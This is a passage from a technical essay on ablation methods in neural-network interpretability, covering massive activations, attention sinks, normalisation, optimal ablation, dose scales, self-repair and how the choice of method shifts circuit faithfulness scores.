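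In both Janzing and colleagues' example and this one, the intervention correctly identifies which inputs the function uses. The function in the first example ignores x₂, and the layer in the second uses h₂. However, the second experiment does not establish that the network normally uses h₂ to make its decision. In Woodward's terms, the dependence on h₂ is causal, but the experiment demonstrates it only where the usual relation between h₁ and h₂ fails.

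So I would not count a new combination as a fault in itself.

Breaking the correlations between components' activations is often the only way to find out which components a later one reads. An explanation of how the network handles ordinary prompts also needs evidence that the same dependence makes a difference among the combinations of activations that ordinary prompts produce. The need to break correlations makes it harder to justify giving a component a value it never takes on its own, because an activation taken from a random prompt breaks them just as well as a zero does.

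Kadu and colleagues measured how much new combinations distort results in one part of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. They overwrote a name mover together with one of the heads that steer it away from the repeated name, and checked whether replacing the name mover had the same effect on the logit difference as it did with the steering head intact. In a typical run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its usual size, though the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, with the criteria fixed in advance, the changes were again small in all eight sentence templates.

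For these heads, effects measured one at a time mostly carried over to combinations that the network doesn't produce on its own. But the experiment set the name mover's output, so it couldn't test whether changing the steering head would have changed that output.

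## Background conditions that an ablation disturbs

Removing a part from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't mean the part was there to suppress howling. The psychologist Richard Gregory uses this example in *Gadgets and understanding the brain* against neurologists who infer what a brain area does from the symptoms that follow its removal. He points out that removing a part produces a different machine, in which each remaining part works in a different "internal environment". The howl is produced by the remaining parts in their new environment, so it shows that the missing part mattered to them but not what it did.

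*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* reports a similar experiment on a chip that ran video games. The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Removing some others stopped only one game. The paper says it would be grossly misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game.

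An attention head can matter in a similarly indirect way. Later components may need its average output μ even if its deviation from that average, δ(x), carries nothing relevant to the task, as with toy component A and its gate. An ablation meant to remove information will also disturb this background condition unless the replacement value preserves μ.

### Enormous constants

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that trained networks rely on constants. It reports that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. These entries appear at the same coordinates on every prompt, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They arise suddenly in layer 2, persist through most of the network and shrink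 in the last few layers. Their values depend very little on the text. Over 100 long texts, the largest entry averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

Each entry in the stream is a sum of outputs from several components, but researchers can still overwrite it with zero or its mean. Sun and colleagues overwrote the enormous entries once per run, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured average accuracy on five reasoning tests and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between, so lower is better.

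| Model and measure | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four activations in LLaMA2-7B, out of about 40,000 at that point in the model for a short text, made the model perform no better than guessing. Fixing them at their means made almost no difference, so their slight variation from text to text hardly matters. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations also did no harm, but that control is less informative because removing a value of 0.2 barely changes the residual stream.

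Not every network depends on its enormous entries to this extent. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They took their means from a different collection of texts, with separate means for the first token and for later ones. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
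|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Mean ablation did no harm in any of the five models, but the damage from zero ablation ranged from none to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zero ablation would damage. A constant may therefore be huge even though the network doesn't need it, and only an experiment that removes the constant can show whether the network does.

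A more recent experiment suggests one way such constants might help. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the four largest entries in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, which reduced its accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. Zeroing the six largest in Pythia-160M reduced accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%. In both models, zeroing the same number of random entries changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

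Fahradyan and colleagues argue that a very large entry keeps later units far from the thresholds at which they switch on or off, so small changes to the input seldom flip them. They tested this with slight input changes designed to mislead the model, which altered about 41% of the Shakespeare model's predictions before the ablation and about 98% after it. If they are right, zeroing the entries changes how the rest of the network responds to everything else, much as Gregory describes for the radio.

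### A change of scale

A constant can also matter through its effect on normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula for the version in Meta's Llama models, leaving out a learned scaling factor. For a stream vector h with d entries and length ‖h‖,

normalised h = √d · h ÷ ‖h‖

In a simple example, the stream has only two entries. Component P writes 24 into the first entry on every prompt, and component Q writes into the second. The sign of Q's output gives the answer, and its size is 7 when the evidence is strong and 1 when it is weak. A later component reads only the second entry, after normalisation.

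| Case | Stream | Length | Second entry after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P intact, strong evidence | (24, 7) | 25 | 0.40 |
| P intact, weak evidence | (24, 1) | 24.02 | 0.06 |
| P zeroed, strong evidence | (0, 7) | 7 | 1.41 |
| P zeroed, weak evidence | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |

Zeroing P makes the strong signal 3.6 times as large and the weak signal 24 times as large, although Q's output hasn't changed. The two signals also become equal, so nothing that reads the second entry can distinguish strong evidence from weak. Removing P therefore destroys information that came from Q, even though P carried no information about the evidence. Mean and resample ablation would both leave P's output at 24 and have no effect.

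To check how much of P's effect is due to the change of scale, a researcher could save the divisor from the intact run and reuse it in the ablated run. This resembles zeroing a head while reusing saved attention patterns. In the example, the second entry would then keep its original values of 0.40 and 0.06, so the whole effect on the later component comes from the scale.

The enormous entries in real models can have a similar effect at the tokens where they occur. In LLaMA2-13B, whose stream vector has 5,120 entries, the two largest are about 1,264 and 781, both at the first token. If all the others were of median size, 0.4, zeroing these two would shorten the vector from about 1,486 to about 29, and normalisation would then magnify everything else at that token about fiftyfold. The true factor is probably smaller, since some of the remaining entries are well above the median.

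### Attention that rests on the first token

An attention head divides its attention among the current token and earlier ones in shares that add up to 100%, even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head. In that case, many heads direct most of their attention to the first token. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning.

Suppose an attention head gives the first token a score of 4 and three later tokens a score of 0 each. Their shares of attention are proportional to e⁴ (about 54.6) and e⁰ (1), so the first token gets 94.8% and the other three get 5.2% between them. If an ablation elsewhere lowers the first token's score to 0, each token gets 25%. The three later tokens now get 75% between them, more than 14 times their previous share, although neither they nor the head were ablated.

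In trained models, the sinks are often the tokens whose vectors have a few enormous entries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains this through normalisation. Those entries dominate the vector, so normalising it gives nearly the same result whatever the token was, and heads can use the result like a fixed parameter. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that what a layer's attention draws from these tokens is nearly identical at every position in a text and similar across texts, so it adds a nearly constant term to the attention output.

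Ablating a single component can disrupt this arrangement throughout a network. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the output of the first layer's MLP block in LLaMA3-8B, only at the first token, prevented attention sinks from forming at any depth.

When every prompt begins with the same special token, that block's activation at the first position is the same on every prompt, because tokens receive information only from earlier tokens and the first token has none before it. Replacing the activation with the position's own mean, or with a donor's activation from the same position, would leave it unchanged. Mean and resample ablation would therefore make the block's output at the first token appear irrelevant, while zero ablation would indicate that attention across the whole network depends on it.

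Mean ablation gives a different result if the researcher averages over all positions. Suppose a block writes 2,000 into one entry at the first of 100 tokens and 0 at the others. The overall average is 20, so writing it everywhere would remove 99% of the constant at the first token and add a constant at 99 tokens that never had one. This would disturb the network's background conditions about as badly as zero ablation.

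Some networks don't need their enormous entries for attention sinks. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixed the three coordinates with the largest entries at either zero or their median after every layer. The share of attention on the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9% in Llama-3-8B, but stayed at about 55% in GPT-2 and rose from 64% to 71% in Pythia-410M. The average prediction error (in natural-log units) rose by at least 4.5 in all three models, whereas fixing random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. So in GPT-2 and Pythia, the three coordinates must support something other than attention to the first token.

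These results seem to conflict with Owen and colleagues' finding that zeroing GPT-2's enormous entries changed its perplexity by less than 1%. The likely explanation is that they zeroed particular entries in one layer, while Li overwrote whole coordinates throughout the network. Li notes that this is a stronger intervention than the one in the 2024 experiment. Li also used only eight texts. Whether a constant seems important can therefore depend on how much a zero ablation overwrites.

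A background condition can also vary in strength. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing attention sinks completely made models worse but weakening them moderately made them better, so their strength after training wasn't the best one.

Attention to the first token doesn't fully explain why a head matters, either. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) zeroed groups of heads at successive stages of training. In two cases, zeroing the heads that later attended to the first token already harmed the models about two billion training tokens before that attention pattern formed.

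### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

Neuroscientists run into the same problem when they switch off part of a brain. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted learned movements, and that briefly silencing an area called Nif in songbirds disrupted their song. Yet both skills recovered on their own after the same areas were permanently destroyed.

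Silencing Nif disrupted the birds' song by disturbing activity in HVC, a downstream area that controls song. When the researchers destroyed Nif instead, HVC's activity and the song both returned to normal within days. The birds could therefore sing without Nif, but only after HVC had recovered from losing its input.

Neurologists call such remote effects diaschisis, which von Monakow first described. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* defines it as a loss of neuronal activity caused by the sudden loss of input from a damaged region.

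Ablating a component resembles sudden silencing because the network's weights don't change, so later components can't adapt to the loss as HVC did. Other components sometimes compensate within the same run, but only through responses that training had already produced. The nearest equivalent to a permanent lesion would be deleting the component and training the network further. If performance recovered, that would show that the network could perform well without the component, but not that the component had contributed nothing before, because the extra training might have built a substitute. The songbird study is more convincing than recovery alone because the researchers also observed the disturbance in HVC and watched it fade.

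Biologists distinguish between instructive and permissive roles. A factor is instructive if it determines which of several outcomes occurs, and permissive if it only allows the process to run. A radio's tuning dial is instructive because it selects the station. The power supply is permissive because the radio is silent without it, but it doesn't affect which station plays.

Toy component C is instructive and component A is permissive. Silencing alone can't distinguish the two roles, since the behaviour may fail in either case. A better test is to give the component other values it ordinarily takes. If the answer changes to match the value, the role is instructive. If the answer stays the same for all those values but the behaviour fails without the component, the role is permissive. A single head can have both roles, with δ(x) helping to select the name and μ keeping later components working.

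### Background or part of the mechanism?

Researchers could treat a component that supplies only a constant either as part of the mechanism or as a background condition, like the oxygen a match needs to burn.

One reason to call such a component background is that it doesn't help explain the behaviour being studied. If a component outputs the same vector whether the correct name is "Mary" or "John", it can't account for why GPT-2 small chooses one over the other. Counting everything the behaviour needs would also make circuits less informative, because a component that keeps attention or normalisation stable may be in the circuit for every behaviour. Similarly, listing the 1,560 transistors that every game requires wouldn't explain how Donkey Kong differs from Space Invaders.

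Experiments also show that simple fixed parameters can do the same job. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which each head had an extra learned key and value that didn't depend on the text. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no enormous entries. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes those entries as implicit biases that a network doesn't need when it has explicit ones. Owen and colleagues found this remedy ineffective in some cases, but *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changes to the architecture can suppress either enormous entries or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. It seems reasonable to count a component as a fixed parameter if fixed parameters could replace it.

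One reason to count the constants as part of the mechanism, however, is that a mechanism is supposed to produce the behaviour. Millière and Buckner describe mechanistic explanations as covering the entities and activities "responsible for producing or maintaining" a phenomenon. A circuit rebuilt from a description that left out the constants might produce nothing sensible. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket as a component for much the same reason.

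The comparison with oxygen is also imperfect because oxygen comes from outside the match, while the network computes its own constants, sometimes with dedicated components. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that the fourth block writes the enormous entries into the residual stream and the sixty-second cancels them by writing values of the opposite sign. It would be odd to leave this out of an account of how the model works.

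What counts as constant also depends on the prompts. If a researcher added some French prompts, a head that signals that the text is in English would move from the background into the mechanism, even though the network had not changed. Defenders of the background view can accept this, because researchers define a behaviour partly by the prompts on which they study it. But these defenders should then present the circuit as explaining only the differences among those prompts.

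Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. An explanation of why the network outputs one name rather than another can leave constants in the background, but an explanation of everything needed to output a name has to include them.

The choice of replacement value usually settles the matter before the experiment begins. Let M now stand for the network's score, such as the logit difference. The effect of zeroing a component splits exactly into two parts:

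M(x; a(x)) − M(x; 0) = [M(x; a(x)) − M(x; μ)] + [M(x; μ) − M(x; 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of mean ablation, and the second is the effect of then removing the mean as well. If a component always outputs μ, the first bracket is zero no matter what the rest of the network does with that constant, so mean ablation treats the component as background. Zero ablation also includes the second bracket, so it counts any constant whose removal changes the score. Researchers decide whether to count such constants when they choose the ablation, so neither result is independent evidence about whether a constant should be treated as background.

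In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing the enormous entries raised the natural log of perplexity by about 7.1. Replacing them with their means left perplexity at 4.88, so essentially all of the increase belongs to the second bracket. Reporting the two brackets separately would let readers use whichever standard suits their question.

The division doesn't always separate lost information from a disturbed background. Toy component B has a mean of 0, so the whole effect of zeroing it falls in the first bracket, even though its variation carries no information. In this case, only resample ablation preserves the background.

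The same decision affects faithfulness tests. When researchers fix the components outside a circuit at their means, those components still supply their constants, so the circuit can score well without including any of the suppliers. When researchers set those components to zero instead, the circuit has to include every supplier that the behaviour needs. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether to include a connection that carries only each token's position, even in a small model compiled from a known program.

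## Removing information and inserting false information

A replacement value can insert false information as well as remove information. For example, toy component C outputs the sign of the right answer. If a researcher replaces this output with 0 on a positive prompt, the rest of the network produces its answer without C's signal. If the researcher replaces it with −1, later components receive the signal of a negative prompt, and the network ranks the wrong answer first.

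Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information about the input and "spoofing" for the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the network process the input as if it were a different input, as −1 does here. The false information can also contradict the information in other components, so that the network processes the input in a way it never processed any input during training.

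Li and Janson's smallest example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on one component to tell them apart and always gives the correct label a probability of 100%. If an ablation only deleted the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. Inserting the activation from the other input makes it give the wrong label a probability of 100%. They measure the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the ablated network gives the same probabilities as the intact one and grows without limit as the ablated network's probability for the intact network's most likely answer approaches 0. In this example, the divergence is about 0.69 after deletion and infinite after insertion.

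In this example, the component ordinarily produces both activations, so spoofing doesn't require an off-distribution value. Conversely, an off-distribution value doesn't cause spoofing if later components respond to it as they would to the original. Li and Janson think this makes their distinction more precise than the general worry about off-distribution activations, which applies to nearly any intervention.

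### The least harmful constant

Spoofing would be less of a problem if networks had a value that meant "this component is not working". Training with dropout, which zeroes random parts of the network, gives zero roughly that meaning, but retraining changes the network under study. Li and Janson add that dropout encourages a network to spread each computation over several components, which makes behaviours harder to localise.

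They look instead for the best value in the network as it is, by asking how well the network could have done on a task without the component. In the notation used for the other ablations, the loss gap of a replacement value v is

gap(v) = average over inputs x of KL(M(x; a(x)), M(x; v))

Optimal ablation uses the value a* that makes this gap smallest. No formula gives a* for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent, taking many small steps to reduce the gap.

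They prove that no total ablation, meaning one whose replacement value is independent of the input, can have a smaller gap:

1. A total ablation draws its replacement V without regard to x. (Zero and mean ablation draw the same value every time.)
2. Take only the runs in which V equals some particular v. Because V is independent of x, the inputs in those runs are distributed like inputs in general, so their average loss is gap(v).
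3. By the definition of a*, gap(v) is at least gap(a*), whatever v is.
4. The ablation's overall loss is an average of such terms, so it is at least gap(a*) too.

Step 2 fails with paired donors because the inputs that receive a given v are not representative of all inputs, so v may suit them better than any single constant would.

Toy component C shows how large the difference can be. If the two answers are the only possible outputs, the intact network's score of 3 gives the right answer a probability of 95%. Setting C to 0 lowers this to 73%, for a gap of 0.17, and by symmetry no constant does better. Random donors leave the probability unchanged half the time and lower it to 27% the other half, for an average gap of 0.54. Mean ablation and random donors had the same average score, 1, but the gap for random donors is three times as large because the KL divergence weights confident errors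 heavily.

If the network's output depended linearly on the activation and the loss were the squared error, a* would be the mean. Real networks are seldom linear, so the mean can be a very poor choice, as it was for toy component B.

### The comparison on GPT-2 small

In 2024 Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect object task by separately ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Their paired donors were the same sentences with different names. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if a method ranks the components by importance in the same order as paired donors do.

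| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with paired donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random donor | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Paired donor | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the whole excess is spoofing, as Li and Janson believe, spoofing accounts for two thirds of the mean-ablation gap and nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap for the median component. They also think the high correlation between optimal constants and paired donors suggests that both mostly measure deletion.

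However, the median overstates how well the two agree. The average gap for paired donors is more than eight times the average for optimal constants, so for some components paired donors must do far more damage than optimal constants do.

Details of the procedure also affect the other rows. The prompts came from templates with different wording, so a random donor often replaced the activation for one kind of word with the activation for another. Li and Janson suspect that this mismatch raised the gap for random donors. That gap was much lower on a task where all the prompts shared one template. Li and Janson's means were specific to each token position but, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, not to each template, so each mean blended activations for different kinds of words. But their zero ablation left the first token alone, because a component's output there is the same for every prompt.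 Zeroing that output too might have removed constants that attention depends on and made zero ablation look even worse.

They then searched for circuits, replacing everything outside each circuit by one of the methods. For circuits with 1,000 edges, the gap with optimal constants was 32% lower than with paired donors, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random donors. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits. Optimal constants also gave by far the lowest gaps on a task about years, where GPT-2 small has to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

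The circuit experiments differ from the proof in more than scale. The proof doesn't cover paired donors, and in the experiments Li and Janson used a single constant for each component at nearly all token positions, while the other methods could use different values at different positions.

Circuits that researchers worked out by hand also looked better under optimal ablation. For the indirect object task, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% below the hand-made circuit's. With the other methods, a search found circuits with fewer edges and a gap 84–85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the hand-made circuits probably contain the important components, so the other methods must be penalising them for spoofing by components outside the circuits. This is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-made circuits are nearly right, which is part of what a faithfulness test is meant to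 check.

### Can a fitted value hide a loss?

Li and Janson attribute any excess over the optimal gap entirely to spoofing. They argue that lost information can't explain the additional harm, because the optimal constant does less harm than the replacements in other total ablations while carrying no more information about the input.

A small network shows where this can go wrong. Components D and E both output s, the sign of the right answer, but a later component ignores E unless D's output is above 4, which never happens when the network runs undisturbed. With L as the logit of the positive answer minus that of the negative one:

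L = 3 · (output of D), if D's output is at most 4

L = 3 · (output of E), if D's output is above 4

The intact network gets its answer from D alone. Setting D to its mean, 0, gives L = 0 and a probability of 50% for each answer, which is what deletion alone ought to produce. Setting D to 5 lets E's signal through and restores the right answer on every prompt, so the optimal gap is 0. Under Li and Janson's rule, the whole mean gap would then count as spoofing, even though setting D to 0 inserted no false information. The fitted constant, 5, compensated for the lost information by opening a hidden pathway, an example of what Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence.

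The proof still holds in this case, and optimal ablation correctly measures how well the network could have done without D. But it is misleading about what the intact network relies on. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may make the network use mechanisms it otherwise wouldn't. They think this unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many dormant duplicates would waste capacity. But Chen and colleagues found two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small, which makes this argument less reassuring for the simple tasks on which researchers usually test circuits.

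Fitting also adds many free parameters to the search, about 18,000 when all of GPT-2 small's heads and MLP blocks are ablated at once with one constant vector per component. Li and Janson's search fits these while choosing edges, so a good score may partly reflect constants that happen to suit that circuit.

A fitted constant can also shift toward the most common answer. If 90% of prompts had a positive answer, the best constant for toy component C would be about 0.6 instead of 0, and the gap would fall from 0.17 to about 0.08. The component would look about half as important even though its function hadn't changed. Mean ablation has the same weakness, since the mean would rise to 0.8.

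Another of Li and Janson's experiments allows more direct compensation. They looked for the layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, that recall facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They removed the subject from the prompt, restored one component or group of layers from the intact run and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. When they removed the subject with Gaussian noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the probability. With a fitted constant, restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6%. They fitted a separate constant for each restoration to maximise the recovery, which could explain some of the increase. It can't explain all the results, because the fitted constants gave lower recoveries for layers around the middle of the model, averaging 1.7% compared with 7.0% under noise. They measured all of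 these recoveries on facts they hadn't used for fitting.

Li and Janson fit the constant to the intact network's own predictions, including its mistakes, so the ablated network can never score better than the intact one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, instead fits it to minimize cross-entropy on the task data. This rewards correct answers, so the ablated network could outperform the intact network it is supposed to help explain.

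Optimal ablation has not replaced the simpler methods. Li and Subramani list it among the alternatives to zero ablation, but used mean ablation for their own check. The optimal gap seems most useful as a lower limit on the performance lost when a constant replaces a component. If the gap is large, no constant can stand in for the component on that task. A small gap means the network can do the task nearly as well with a constant in place, but researchers still need to check whether the intact network does it the same way.

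The excess is better described as avoidable harm. Zeroing toy component A closes the gate. Other constants keep it open, so Li and Janson would count all of the damage as spoofing. But A never carried information about the answer, and zeroing it doesn't insert false information about the input.

### Every replacement as a dose

Deletion and spoofing look like different kinds of effect, but they can also be points on one scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, define such a scale for pairs of prompts with opposite right answers. For a component whose activation is a single number, the dose of a replacement value v is

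λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the clean one.

Suppose the activation is 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the partner. Then m is 4 and Δ is −4, which gives these doses:

- the clean value, 6: 2(4 − 6) ÷ (−4) = 1
- a dataset mean of 5: 2(4 − 5) ÷ (−4) = 0.5
- the partner's value, 2: 2(4 − 2) ÷ (−4) = −1
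- zero: 2(4 − 0) ÷ (−4) = −2

A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 reverses it. In this example, mean ablation leaves half of the signal in place, and zero ablation reverses the signal at twice its natural strength.

Δ has the opposite sign on the partner prompt, so the same constant has the opposite dose. A value of 5 has a dose of −0.5 there, and zero has a dose of +2. Every constant except the midpoint therefore supports the right answer on one prompt as strongly as it supports the wrong answer on the other. The midpoint supports neither answer, so it is the only constant that, in Li and Janson's terms, deletes without spoofing. If the rest of the network treated the two prompts symmetrically and its output depended linearly on the activation, the midpoint would also be the optimal constant for this pair.

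But the midpoint differs from pair to pair, so no single constant is neutral for all of them. Pairs whose activations differ only slightly can produce large doses because the formula divides by that difference. If the two activations were 4.5 and 3.5, zero would have a dose of −8 on the clean prompt. Ahmad and colleagues found that even mean ablation, which is close to neutral on average when both answers are equally common, reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

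Random donors from a balanced set of similar prompts are also neutral on average, but rarely in a single run. A donor with the same answer as the original prompt gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while a donor with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1.

One number is not always enough to describe the dose for a vector, such as the whole output of a head. A replacement vector usually doesn't lie on the line between the two activations, so its dose depends on which direction in the vector a later component reads.

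### How much self-repair there seems to be

When researchers ablate a component, later components often change their output and partly make up for the loss, as other heads did for the name movers in GPT-2 small. This is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures it as the drop in the correct token's logit expected from losing an ablated head's direct contribution, minus the drop that actually occurs. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

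Some of this comes from normalisation, and that part depends on the replacement. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then magnifies what remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was greatest, this magnification occurred on 100% of tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation from random donors. For another head in that model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. Across many layers of several models, normalisation made up for very roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution under resample ablation. The study therefore recommends avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation divisor fixed.

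The study found another source of self-repair in neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head has written. If the head adds 1 to a logit and the neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has taken over the head's work. Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss, so the study concluded that it probably has no single explanation.

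Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components respond to the ablated component in proportion to its signal, in the intact network as much as in the ablated one. A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on after a loss or responds gradually, so they varied the strength of the ablation.

They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. They set the core to different doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions (neurons, or single directions in the output of an attention head or MLP block) contributed to the verdict. For each one, they replaced its activation with the value it had on the partner prompt, with the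 partner's core set to the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell.

Their proposed law is a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and the slope γ is the direction's response to the core. The direction is called a counterweight if γ is negative, because it pushes against the core's signal, and a relay if γ is positive. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B reduced the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model, but increased it by 0.47 when the core took its partner's value.

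Counterweights can make the amount of self-repair depend heavily on the replacement. Take the component with activations of 6 and 2 again, and suppose it directly adds 4λ to the margin while one later counterweight adds −λ:

| Replacement | Dose | Direct contribution | Counterweight | Margin | Apparent self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (6) | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Dataset mean (5) | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
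| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partner's value (2) | −1 | −4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Zero (0) | −2 | −8 | 2 | −6 | 3 |

Zero ablation seems to reveal six times as much self-repair as mean ablation, although the counterweight follows the same rule throughout. Differences in dose could also explain some of the apparent noise in earlier studies. *The Hydra Effect* used activations from 15 donor prompts for each ablation and found that results varied substantially between donors, as expected if each donor gives a different dose, but nobody has yet reanalysed those results on the dose scale.

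Of the 81 directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. The claim that 68 directions follow the law is based on this result, which shows that they respond to the core but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines accounted for 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. Curves with a quadratic term had about a sixth of the squared error, so the linear law is a good approximation but not exact.

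The approximation also holds only over a limited range. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and most directions no longer follow their lines, so the last row of the table above extends the approximation further than the evidence allows. This limits its use in explaining ablation in general, because zero and mean ablation often deliver doses outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation of two name mover heads in GPT-2 small and found that 8% of prompt pairs fell outside the range for one head and 40% for the other.

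Ahmad and colleagues also ran a test on a circuit that other researchers had chosen. They varied the dose of these two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven had a clear slope and a roughly straight response, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the heads that Wang and colleagues had classified as backups. The head with by far the steepest slope was already known for suppressing names that the network is about to output. Of the other three heads, two barely responded and one had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head.

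The backup heads' response in this circuit grows smoothly as the name movers' signal weakens, so they probably don't switch on only after a failure. The compensation can still be real. A head whose "own" term is 0.5 and whose slope is −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact network and 0.5 once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a standing opposition that the ablation removes, but it can also be described as a backup that takes over gradually. Either way, the change in the output understates what the name movers contributed.

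The claim of a single explanation is also too strong for zero ablation. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation caused at most 4.5% of the changes they checked in three of their models, which seems to conflict with the earlier figure of about 30%. The figures probably differ because they swapped signals instead of removing them, and a swap need not shorten the residual stream. They accept that normalisation still has an effect when researchers delete a component's output, and recommend controlling for it. Self-repair under zero ablation can therefore involve both a change of scale and the response of counterweights.

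Some evidence suggests that the slopes reflect the trained network and not just the experiment. In all four models, directions whose weights were better aligned with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But alignment predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, and it couldn't predict whether the direction would be a counterweight or a relay.

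These results come from one true-or-false task and one small circuit, both with only two competing answers. Ahmad and colleagues say that a component would count against their account elsewhere if it hardly responded to the core in the intact network but became active once the core was ablated. They found no such component among the heads they tested in GPT-2 small, but they don't rule out finding one in other networks.

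## How faithfulness scores change with the ablation method

Wang and colleagues used one procedure to get a faithfulness score of 87% for their indirect object circuit. Miller and colleagues, who studied a wider range of variations than Zhang and Nanda had, tested the same circuit in several other reasonable ways, and some of the scores were well above 100%.

### Six choices behind one score

They specify an ablation test by six choices:

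| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | heads |
| What to overwrite | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, another prompt's activation, noise | mean |
| Token positions | all positions together, or each separately | each separately |
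| Direction | remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | remove |
| Set | the circuit or its complement | complement |

The last two choices give four tests. Two are the necessity and sufficiency tests on a clean prompt. The other two start from a corrupted prompt, where restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back and restoring the complement's should not.

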